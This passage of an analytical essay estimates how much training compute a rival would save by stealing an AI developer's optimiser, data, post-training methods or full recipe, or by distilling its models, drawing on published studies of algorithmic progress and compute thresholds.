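An optimiser can also reduce the data needed for training but make training take longer. In *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons that gave both the same data. When the two were compared by training time, AdamW won on the language models, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of its training time. The models were small and the software was unoptimised, and Wen and colleagues cite work that brought the overhead below 10 per cent. The rule of thumb leaves out an optimiser's own calculations, so a developer that used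 it to estimate its compute would report the saving in tokens but not the extra calculations.

Nearly all of these studies measure loss at the end of the main training run, but developers train their models further before releasing them. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that when the main run used enough data, models trained with AdamW outperformed those trained with Muon after fine-tuning. Larger models needed less data per parameter for AdamW to overtake Muon. Muon's gain in the main run may therefore overstate how much compute it saves in producing a finished model.

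A 1.1- to 1.6-fold gain would bring a run below a threshold only if it was already close. Muon is also public. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that its models use Muon for most of their components. A rival could still steal the rules for adjusting the settings as models grow. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that without good rules, Muon may save no compute in a large run.

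### Why the gains do not multiply

A training recipe combines many such improvements. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the combined gain equals the product of the individual gains. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Rescaling the signals before each block of the network instead of after it gave the largest gain from a single change, 1.87. AdamW gave a gain of 1.67 over an older and simpler optimiser. A newer way of representing word order gave a gain of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate during training made less than 5 per cent difference.

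They then compared whole recipes. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, the kind of language model that transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. For improvements made to the transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. The measured figures come from trends fitted across many models. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 5.9 and 2.7, still below the predictions.

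Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a training recipe suit one another, so removing one component from a modern recipe may do more harm than adding it to an older recipe would do good. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, which might then drive worse than the Model T did. Judging the modern engine by that swap would overstate its value, because some of the lost performance would come from the mismatch between the old engine and the newer car.

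Multiplying separate gains can also overstate how much compute a theft would save. Suppose a rival needs 10^26 FLOP and steals several methods whose separate gains multiply to 3.55. By that estimate, its run would need only 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the combined gain is really 1.33, the run would still need 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The stolen methods also may not suit the rival's own training recipe. A thief who gets the complete recipe avoids that problem, which gives companies another reason to compartmentalize their secrets.

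### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues could explain only a small part of the past decade's progress with gains measured on small models. To find the rest, they trained transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes and compared how quickly they improved as compute increased. For each design, the part of the loss that training can remove followed a power law:

loss = A × C^(−α)

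The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. If C is the compute the LSTM needs to reach a given loss, the transformer's gain is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it almost doubles with each tenfold increase in C. A transformer with components from 2017 had an exponent of 0.089. Because this is close to the modern transformer's exponent, the later improvements save roughly the same proportion of compute in a run of any size.

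Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute used in notable models of 2023. At that level, replacing the LSTM with a transformer gives a 352-fold gain in efficiency, and adopting the Chinchilla rule gives a 3.7-fold gain. Everything else they count, including mixture-of-experts, gives only a 2.6-fold gain. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule, the two scale-dependent changes, account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that a handful of such changes produced much of the measured gain in efficiency.

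The total is extrapolated a long way from very small models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, which by the rule of thumb implies a run of about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, about 65,000 times smaller than the runs the estimate applies to. The final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The total has also changed between versions of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930 in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The share due to the two scale-dependent changes has moved much less. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory where most of the team works, put it at 91 per cent in a summary of the first version.

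No rival still trains LSTMs, so no theft could produce a gain of 352. But an unpublished method might also have a gain that grows with compute, and the size of the run would then determine how much a thief saves. Take a hypothetical method with this gain:

f(C) = (C / 10^20)^0.1

C is again the compute the rival would need without the method.

| Compute without the method (FLOP) | Gain | Compute with the method (FLOP) |
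|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1 | 10^20 |
| 10^23 | 2 | 5 × 10^22 |
| 10^25 | 3.2 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

The growth in this example is realistic. Under Tian and colleagues' formula, the gain from a mixture-of-experts model using 3.1 per cent of its experts also rises roughly as C^0.1, or by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute.

A thief who wants to match the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model saves three-quarters of its compute. The saving falls to half for a model that would have taken 10^23 FLOP, and to nothing at 10^20 FLOP. A stolen method of this kind would therefore help small groups less than large ones, even though small groups would benefit most from cheaper training.

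The example also shows why small trials can mislead. At 10^21 FLOP, the method has a gain of only 1.26. A regulator who tested a leaked copy at that size and assumed a constant gain would expect the 10^26 run to need 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the true figure. Small trials could also overstate an optimiser's benefit to large runs if its gain shrinks with scale, as Wen and colleagues found for Muon.

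Forethought points out that a limit on the size of training runs would be more effective if most algorithmic progress is scale-dependent, because the limit would also reduce the gains from better algorithms. In the example, a rival limited to 10^24 FLOP could match a model that used to take 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but could not train at the scale where the method is equivalent to quadrupling its compute.

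How long a thief's advantage lasts may also depend on scale. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to discover as runs grow, because at a large enough scale even a poor implementation clearly beats the older method. A state with very large clusters might therefore have soon found the method itself, so stealing it would help little. Gundlach and colleagues note that such a method can look unimpressive in small experiments, so a rival that can't run large ones may never recognise its value. Stealing the method could help that rival much more, if it can get enough chips for one large run.

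## How better data and post-training reduce the compute of a training run

Every token in a training run takes the same compute, whether it comes from a chemistry textbook or a page of spam. A developer who replaces the spam with more useful text can therefore reach the same performance with fewer tokens and less compute. Better post-training can also reduce compute. A rival could steal the methods behind these savings. It could also get similar savings without the methods, by training on the outputs of a developer's public model.

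### From a web crawl to a training set

Most companies that release models say little about how they prepared the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute that published its data and code along with the models.

The researchers started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, containing 252.6 billion documents. After extracting the readable text, they used simple rules to discard spam, adult sites, pages not in English, and pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive. This removed 84.6 per cent of the documents. The rules closely follow those of DataComp-LM, a 2024 project that published a large pool of web text and methods for filtering it, so a rival doesn't need to steal them.

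The next step was deduplication. A model learns less each time it sees the same page again, and very little after a handful of repetitions. Ettinger and colleagues deleted exact copies, which made up 67 per cent of the remaining documents. They then removed near-copies, such as the same article under two headers, and long passages that recurred across the collection. Deduplication reduced the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

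Small programs then sorted these documents into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. The quality program was trained to distinguish good answers and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text, so it favoured pages that resembled what the developers wanted the model to write. Developers can describe their choice of training examples for this program in a sentence or two, yet that choice affects which of several trillion tokens the model is trained on. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a blog post about how open developers should use their chips, credits quality filtering with making the tokens in one public dataset, FineWeb-Edu, about eight times as efficient.

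Mixing means choosing how much of each group to use. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each on a different mix, and used their test results to predict the best mix for the full-size run. By the rule of thumb, training each tiny model took 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP, about one two-millionth of the main run for the largest Olmo 3 model. The team repeated some documents, so the final mix contained three times as much code and more than four times as much mathematical web text as they had collected. It used only a little over half of the general web text. The final list of proportions is short enough to fit in an email, but a rival could apply it only after sorting its own data in a similar way.

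Many developers also use existing models to write training text, known as synthetic data. A model might rephrase web pages as clear explanations or invent problems and solve them. According to the same blog post, systematic rephrasing made training 7.7 times faster with a dataset called BeyondWeb. Like the figure for quality filtering, this depends on which older dataset the comparison uses. Epoch AI points out that a model's compute figure usually leaves out the compute that went into a larger model that wrote its data. Some of the apparent saving may therefore be compute that the developer, or someone else, used earlier.

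Finally, the developers chose the order of the training data. The largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text. It then trained on 100 billion tokens with much more mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and on another 100 billion that included many long documents. The developers saved small but valuable sources for these later stages because such sources would have little effect if scattered through trillions of other tokens.

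### What better data saves in controlled tests

Patel and Han, who measured a gain of only 3.7 from better model recipes between 2019 and 2025, also tested public datasets from those years. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset gave a gain of 12 over the oldest. The 2019 dataset contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. The developers of the 2025 dataset drew on the whole web and trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model's performance.

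Patel and Han found that a better dataset improved test scores by roughly the same amount whichever model recipe they paired it with. A rival could therefore benefit from a stolen data method without stealing the victim's architecture. The compute savings don't multiply, however. Multiplying the separate savings of 12x and 3.7x would give 44x, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57x a year, which compounds to only about 15x over six years.

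Their tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, and the results depend heavily on the choice of test. The Pile, one of the datasets, did worse than the older Reddit-based collection, perhaps because its patents, legal opinions and computer code didn't help with those questions. Patel and Han also suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. If a developer filters too strictly, it may have to repeat the remaining documents dozens of times to fill a large run. Nobody has repeated the experiment anywhere near the scale of a frontier run, so the gain of 12 is weak evidence of how much compute a data method would save at that scale.

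Olmo 3 offers a less controlled comparison at a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes it as outperforming the best open models of its size while using one-sixth as many tokens. Ettinger and colleagues make the weaker claim that their model narrows the gap to Qwen 3, a Chinese model with the same number of parameters. In their results, a later version of Olmo 3 beats Qwen 3 on seven of 16 tests and loses on nine.

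By the rule of thumb, Olmo 3's main run took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and a run with six times the tokens would have taken six times as much. But better data may not explain the whole difference. Models of a fixed size gain less and less from additional text, so Qwen's developers may have used much of their extra compute for small improvements. The Allen Institute also trained its model on outputs from other models, so the comparison includes the benefits of distillation.

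### The argument that data drives progress

Before Patel and Han ran their experiments, Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters give algorithms too much credit, because they usually attribute any progress that extra compute can't explain to better algorithms. Millidge thinks much of it comes from better data, and points out that Qwen 3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite a nearly identical architecture and training set-up. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to text, often synthetic, that closely matches the tasks they want their models to perform. They also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge put the revenue of two leading data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each.

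Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds much of this persuasive. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, which would amount to a factor of a million over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' architectures don't differ enough to plausibly explain a reduction that large. Better data could explain part of it, and methods whose gains grow with the size of the training run could explain more. Ho thinks data is the better explanation for the most recent progress, because models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little.

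The evidence for this argument is thin. Millidge offers no detailed measurements and suggests settling the question by training old and new architectures on old and new data. Patel and Han later did something close to this with very small models. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, which counts against the view that those techniques explain it. In an earlier analysis, Ho and colleagues attributed most progress to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the statistical method sometimes reversed the result.

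Alex Fogelson, a co-author of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, has said that the team does not claim that data must explain whatever progress they couldn't trace to architecture and training, although some readers drew that conclusion. The team measured loss, which is not straightforwardly related to performance on useful tasks.

A developer can choose data that makes a model much better at one task without making it much better at predicting text in general. If regulators set a compute threshold to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, a method for selecting or generating data for that ability might let a developer reach it with far less compute than an average over many benchmarks would suggest.

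How much of this a thief could take depends on where the data came from. The cleaned web text for Olmo 3 filled 36.5 terabytes, about 18 times Dean's figure for the weights of a leading model. A rival who knew the procedure could rebuild such a collection from the public archive without copying it. But even if the rival knew how a company commissions expert answers, it would still have to pay for its own, steal the company's files, or get a strong model to write substitutes.

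### What a thief could take from post-training

Developers usually begin post-training by fine-tuning the model on good worked examples, then turn to reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and a program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The settings, practice tasks and graders would all be valuable to a rival that stole them.

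Published experiments show how much the settings matter. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to compare methods, mostly by training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, rises with reinforcement-learning compute, C, along an S-shaped curve:

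R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Training recipes differed in the highest performance they could reach. In one test, a single fix raised this ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generated the model's attempts and the software that trained it gave slightly different probabilities for the same token, which disrupted learning. The fix reduced this mismatch by using higher numerical precision for the last step of the calculation. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had already published the fix, which can be explained in one sentence.

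A compute-equivalent gain can become very large near such a ceiling. Suppose two recipes have these ceilings, and both start at a pass rate of 0.20 with the same C_mid and B = 1. The table shows the compute each would need, in multiples of C_mid.

| Target pass rate | Compute with a ceiling of 0.52 | Compute with a ceiling of 0.61 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| 0.45 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
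| 0.50 | 15 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.55 | Out of reach | 5.8 | No finite value |

The ceilings come from Khatri and colleagues, and the other numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A rival could also raise its ceiling by starting from a larger model. Still, the example shows why a single multiple can't describe a stolen reinforcement-learning recipe. The recipe saves little compute when the target is easy, but it may let the rival reach a hard target that its own method never would at that model size.

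Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that looked better in small runs fell behind in larger ones. Other choices mostly affected speed. For example, one way of organising the work reached almost the same performance ceiling sooner because chips spent less time idle. Like FlashAttention, this shortens a run without reducing the FLOP it uses.

The effect on a run's total compute also depends on how much of it goes to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its main run, so halving the reinforcement-learning compute would have cut the total by less than 2 per cent. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main run, the same halving would cut the total by a quarter. Developers have been moving in that direction. Khatri and colleagues cite a more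 than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

The larger saving comes from using post-training in place of a bigger base model. Epoch AI lists estimates that a typical post-training method improves performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and that early reasoning models made a gain equivalent to about 10 times the compute on difficult science and mathematics tests. These figures apply to particular tests. Companies disclose so little about their post-training compute that Ho doesn't think outsiders can work out a reliable trend.

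The practice tasks, called environments, can be elaborate. Millidge describes close copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon, along with simulated browsers, terminals and file systems, and recordings of people using them. Environments are software, so a thief could copy them, but they are much larger than a list of settings and harder to steal by memorizing.

Good graders can be just as hard to build. A simple program can check whether a sum is right, but checking that a whole codebase has been translated into another programming language without breaking anything may require a highly capable model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses this contrast to explain why developers want access to a rival's best model. A developer with that access may be able to use the model as a grader instead of stealing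 one.

### Copying a model's answers

Companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". The developer only needs to be able to send the teacher questions and keep the answers, without access to its weights, code or staff.

Those answers can improve a student at several stages. CNAS describes developers using a stronger model to write training examples, show its step-by-step reasoning, remove errors from existing data and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. When the teacher cleans data or grades attempts, it performs part of the student's training pipeline, but its outputs still don't contain the optimiser, the data mix or the settings its makers used to keep its own training run stable. A rival who has only the answers must collect new ones when a better version of the teacher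 appears. Ho adds that distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of ability with less compute, but not exceed it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes the largest campaigns on public record. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said they mainly wanted to copy Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which could save it from building its own grader. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

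OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month, and Google reported attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. All three companies are describing traffic on their own systems, which outsiders can't inspect, and would benefit from restrictions on these competitors.

The US government took up the complaint in April. In a memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said this let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). But he conceded that such models "do not replicate the full performance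 of the original" (Defense One, 2026).

The memo promised to help companies detect the campaigns. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill to identify the organisations responsible and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* covers both).

### How much compute distillation saves

CNAS argues that the campaigns must be worthwhile, because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't otherwise spend so much effort on them. It also cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute that the exchanges Anthropic reported contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS notes that even a third of that would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune R1 on worked examples.

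Of the three companies, MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1 per cent. If the exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek got only about 1 to 4 billion tokens from this campaign. That could still be useful, particularly for grading, but a main training run uses trillions of tokens.

Measuring the benefit of distilled data directly would mean training the same model twice, once with the data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the companies' base models nor their data, and that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which might be the easiest skills to distil, but their developers may have concentrated on those skills because they are commercially valuable.

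Epoch AI tentatively concluded from limited public evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several times over. In one example it considered, small Qwen models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 matched the performance of models that had used several times as much compute in the main training run on a set of difficult science questions. On a mathematics test, the reduction was more than a hundredfold. The large difference between the two results suggests that neither is a reliable estimate of the reduction for general ability.

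Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's smaller models that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI treats Olmo 3's sixfold saving in tokens as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because other improvements to the data also helped. A given saving in parameters or tokens doesn't necessarily reduce FLOP by the same factor, and none of these comparisons separates the effect of distillation from that of other changes.

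Small students also perform much worse than their teachers. In the DeepSeek experiments, the teacher scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use, and OpenAI's small models are often worse at tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Kratsios's two statements about distilled models are therefore compatible, because a distilled model can appear to match the original on published tests and still fall short of it elsewhere.

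Whether a training run crosses a compute threshold depends on which compute is counted as well as how much distillation saves. The teacher was trained in an earlier run, and in the campaigns Anthropic described, Anthropic's own chips generated the answers. The student's FLOP count therefore includes the compute used to learn from those answers but not the compute used to produce them. A rival could combine distillation with stolen methods, but the total saving would probably be less than the two savings multiplied together, because good answers from a teacher and a better data pipeline provide some of the same benefits.

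A company can limit what its rivals distil by keeping its strongest models for itself or for selected customers. Epoch AI, following Lambert, thinks that a model needs large-scale reinforcement learning from its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, so a rival with millions of good answers from those models would still have to build environments and pay for that training.

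## How large a saving an unpublished lead is worth

A thief who copies a leading developer's complete recipe gains every improvement in it that the thief didn't already know. Outsiders can't list those improvements, so they can only estimate how fast training methods improve in general and how far ahead the developer might be. Estimates of how much the compute needed for a given performance falls each year range from about 10% to a factor of sixty.

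### Estimating a yearly rate from past models

For some time the usual figure was 3x a year, meaning that each year developers could match the same performance with a third of the compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Algorithmic progress in language models* from 231 models that appeared between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and its amount of training data. They then assumed that better methods make every parameter and every token count for more as the years pass. A simplified version that considers only the data looks like this:

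loss = B / (D × e^(g × t))^β

D is the number of training tokens, t is the years since a reference date, and g is the yearly growth in efficiency. B is a constant, and β measures how strongly extra data lowers the loss. The researchers chose the values that best explained why newer models had lower loss than older ones of similar size. They estimated that compute requirements halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to an efficiency gain of roughly 2x to 6x a year, the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With updated data, Epoch AI gives a far wider interval, from 1.5x to 64x. The estimate covers only the main training run, not post-training.

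The equation also treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examined what happens if methods differ and laboratories' choices of how much data to use vary with their methods. If laboratories with better methods use more data, the calculation attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if better methods let laboratories use less data. In simulations with true growth of 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 16.5 per cent in the first case and 93 per cent in the second.

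Whitfill suspects that the published figure is too high. Experiments that keep the methods fixed put β at about 0.37, but the 2012–2023 data gave about 0.04. Because calculating g involves dividing by β, a β that is nine times too low makes growth look nine times too fast. Dividing the exponent by nine reduces 3x a year to 3^(1/9), or 1.13x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led the original study, has called the objection potentially devastating.

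A later study used test scores in place of loss. Individual tests soon become too easy for new models, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They then assumed that a model's position on the scale depends on its training compute and the quality of its methods:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

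In this model, b stands for the quality of the methods, and k for how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. To find k, the researchers needed families of models that used the same methods but differed in size. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

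That figure depends heavily on 12 models from one company. Two of the Llama families gave rates of 4x and 5x, while the third gave 20x, and the uncertainty ranged from 1x to 50x overall. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the 20x result but found no strong reason to discard it.

The highest estimates come from a simpler method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes a level of capability and finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any before. It then fits a line to those models' compute and release dates to estimate how fast the required compute falls each year. Across many levels of capability, using models from 2023 to 2025, the median was 16x a year and the average, weighted subjectively, was about 60x. The paper's overall estimate was 20x, with an 80 per cent interval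 of 2x to 200x.

Some of these lines pass through only two or three models, and even a line through six implied progress of 30,000x a year. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through the two implies a fivefold improvement every month, or 244-million-fold in a year, but the gap reflects a difference between two companies rather than a month of progress.

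### What inflates the figures

Ho's own best guess is 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x. Unlike the 2024 figure, this estimate is meant to account for all training compute, including post-training. Ho calls the evidence shoddy but thinks several independent approaches would be unlikely to point to fast progress by coincidence. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a rate of 2x to 5x a year (Epoch AI). If that rate is even roughly right, Whitfill's 1.13x is too low for methods and data together.

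The newest combined estimate is lower than Ho's. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four sources and got about 2.5x a year, with a range of roughly 1.5x to 7.5x. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the falling cost of running models, and one of the other sources was about image recognition, so the result is only a loose guide to the compute needed to train a language model.

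Nearly all these estimates share several problems. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, especially for post-training. Developers may also tune newer models for well-known tests, which would make them look more efficient than they are in ordinary use. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image recognition, changing the test or the required score can alter the measured rate of progress about tenfold. Progress towards an easy score looks slow because early models could have reached it with a little more compute, while progress towards a hard score looks very fast because they might never have reached it.

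Two other distortions in the measured rate of progress matter more for theft. Distilled models make progress look faster, but a rival can use distillation without stealing a recipe. If a method's gain grows with the size of the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, the measured rate also rises whenever companies train larger models, even without new inventions. A thief gains nothing from that part of the rate because it already knows about the transformer.

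Steven Byrnes takes this scepticism furthest in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks architectures, optimisers and similar methods have probably improved by less than 10x since 2018, apart from the move to a well-tuned transformer. That is about 30 per cent a year. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and to distillation.

Byrnes also questions a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress was running at about 4x a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, the chips spend more time idle, and the company then writes software to keep them busy again. Byrnes suspects that Amodei might count the new software as algorithmic progress, although it only restores the old level of efficiency. Like FlashAttention, the software wouldn't reduce the FLOP count.

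Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he checked his view against only one example. Nanochat, a small open project, can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this roughly 600-fold saving comes from cheaper hardware (6x), better use of the hardware (2.5x), better learning methods (5x) and better data (8x). Only the last two reduce the FLOP needed, by a combined 40x over seven years, or about 1.7x a year.

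### Catching up and moving the frontier

MIRI distinguishes two kinds of progress that people often treat as one. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is how much better methods improve the most capable models at a given amount of compute. Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly by comparing successive models. To measure frontier progress, they would need to know how well old methods would perform in a training run as large as today's, and nobody has paid for such a run.

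*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a broad test fell 50-fold. Over the same period, the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, and that growth alone could account for all of the improvement in the top score. Better methods mostly helped developers reach existing levels of performance with smaller models.

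The catch-up rate determines how fast governments would have to lower a threshold meant to keep a particular ability out of reach. Barnett cites a range of 3x to 60x a year. At the low end, governments would have to cut the threshold to a third of its previous level each year, and at the high end to a sixtieth.

A thief usually wants to catch up too, since it is aiming at a level the victim has already reached, but its saving depends on how fast the victim's private methods improve. Part of the catch-up rate comes from published methods and distillation, which the rival could have used anyway. The closest published figure may be Ho and colleagues' 9x a year, with estimates from 3x to 40x, for the models with the best methods for their date, whether or not they were the most capable. That figure covers only models whose compute outsiders can estimate.

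### Turning a rate and a lead into a saving

None of these studies estimates what a theft would save. The simple model below uses their rates for illustration and is not a result from the literature. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given target by a factor of r each year, and that a rival knows everything the leading developer knew L years ago but nothing it has learned since, so L is the unpublished lead. The rival then needs r^L times as much compute as the developer to reach the same target. If it steals and successfully applies the complete recipe, its training compute falls by that factor.

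| Unpublished lead | Saving at 3x a year | Saving at 10x a year | Saving at 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 1 year | 3 | 10 | 60 |

A rival might need 10^26 FLOP to train a model with its own methods. Stealing the methods of a developer six months ahead would reduce that to 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP if training efficiency improves 3x a year, 3.2 × 10^25 at 10x, or 1.3 × 10^25 at 60x. At Whitfill's corrected rate of 1.13x, the rival would still need 9.4 × 10^25.

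Aschenbrenner estimates that American laboratories' secrets would be worth a tenfold larger computing cluster to China. For that to be true, the laboratories would have to be about two years ahead if algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, one year ahead at 10x, and just under seven months ahead at 60x.

The 60-fold saving in the table is the least plausible, because the 60x rate measures how quickly followers catch up, which includes gains a rival can get without theft. A company would also struggle to stay a year ahead in a field where followers caught up that quickly. A lead of three to six months and a rate of 3x to 10x a year are more defensible assumptions, and they give savings of about 1.3-fold to 3.2-fold. But nobody outside the companies knows how long their leads are.

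The saving from a single theft shrinks over time because the rival would eventually have learned the same methods. If training efficiency improves by a factor of r each year and the lead is L years, the saving after t years is a factor of r^(L−t). At 10x a year, a six-month lead reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.2 on the day of the theft. If the rival takes three months to adapt the methods before starting its run, the factor falls to 1.8. An informant who keeps supplying new methods would prevent that decline.

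Partial theft also reduces the saving. If training efficiency improves 10x a year and a spy confined to one compartment learned half of a year's improvements, measured on a logarithmic scale, the saving would be 3.2x instead of 10x.

Progress is also less smooth than the formula assumes. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds ways to save compute. Most save about 1.2x, some about 2x, and occasionally one saves about 10x. If the gains multiplied fully, six 1.2x gains in a year would produce about 3x, and a thief who stole three months' worth would get one or two of them. If those three months included a 10x discovery, the thief would save far more than the table shows.

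### Why the best model may not have the best methods

The gap in capability between two companies' models is not a reliable measure of L. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the leading models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, and the ten most capable were within about 0.2 units of one another. Several companies were therefore only a few months apart in capability, but their methods could have been further apart than that, or equally advanced.

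Suppose one company's model is six months ahead in capability, or 0.275 units. With the average value of k, the company could get that lead by using the same methods as its rivals and about five times as much compute. In that case, a rival who stole its recipe would save no compute. But a company with excellent methods and few chips might release models no better than anyone else's, and stealing its recipe could save a rival a lot of compute.

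Mertens and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a regression that divided each model's score between training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own advantage and whatever remained. Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Shared progress was worth 7.5x in compute over the whole study, or about 3.5x a year, but all of that gain appeared between the first and second of the study's three periods.

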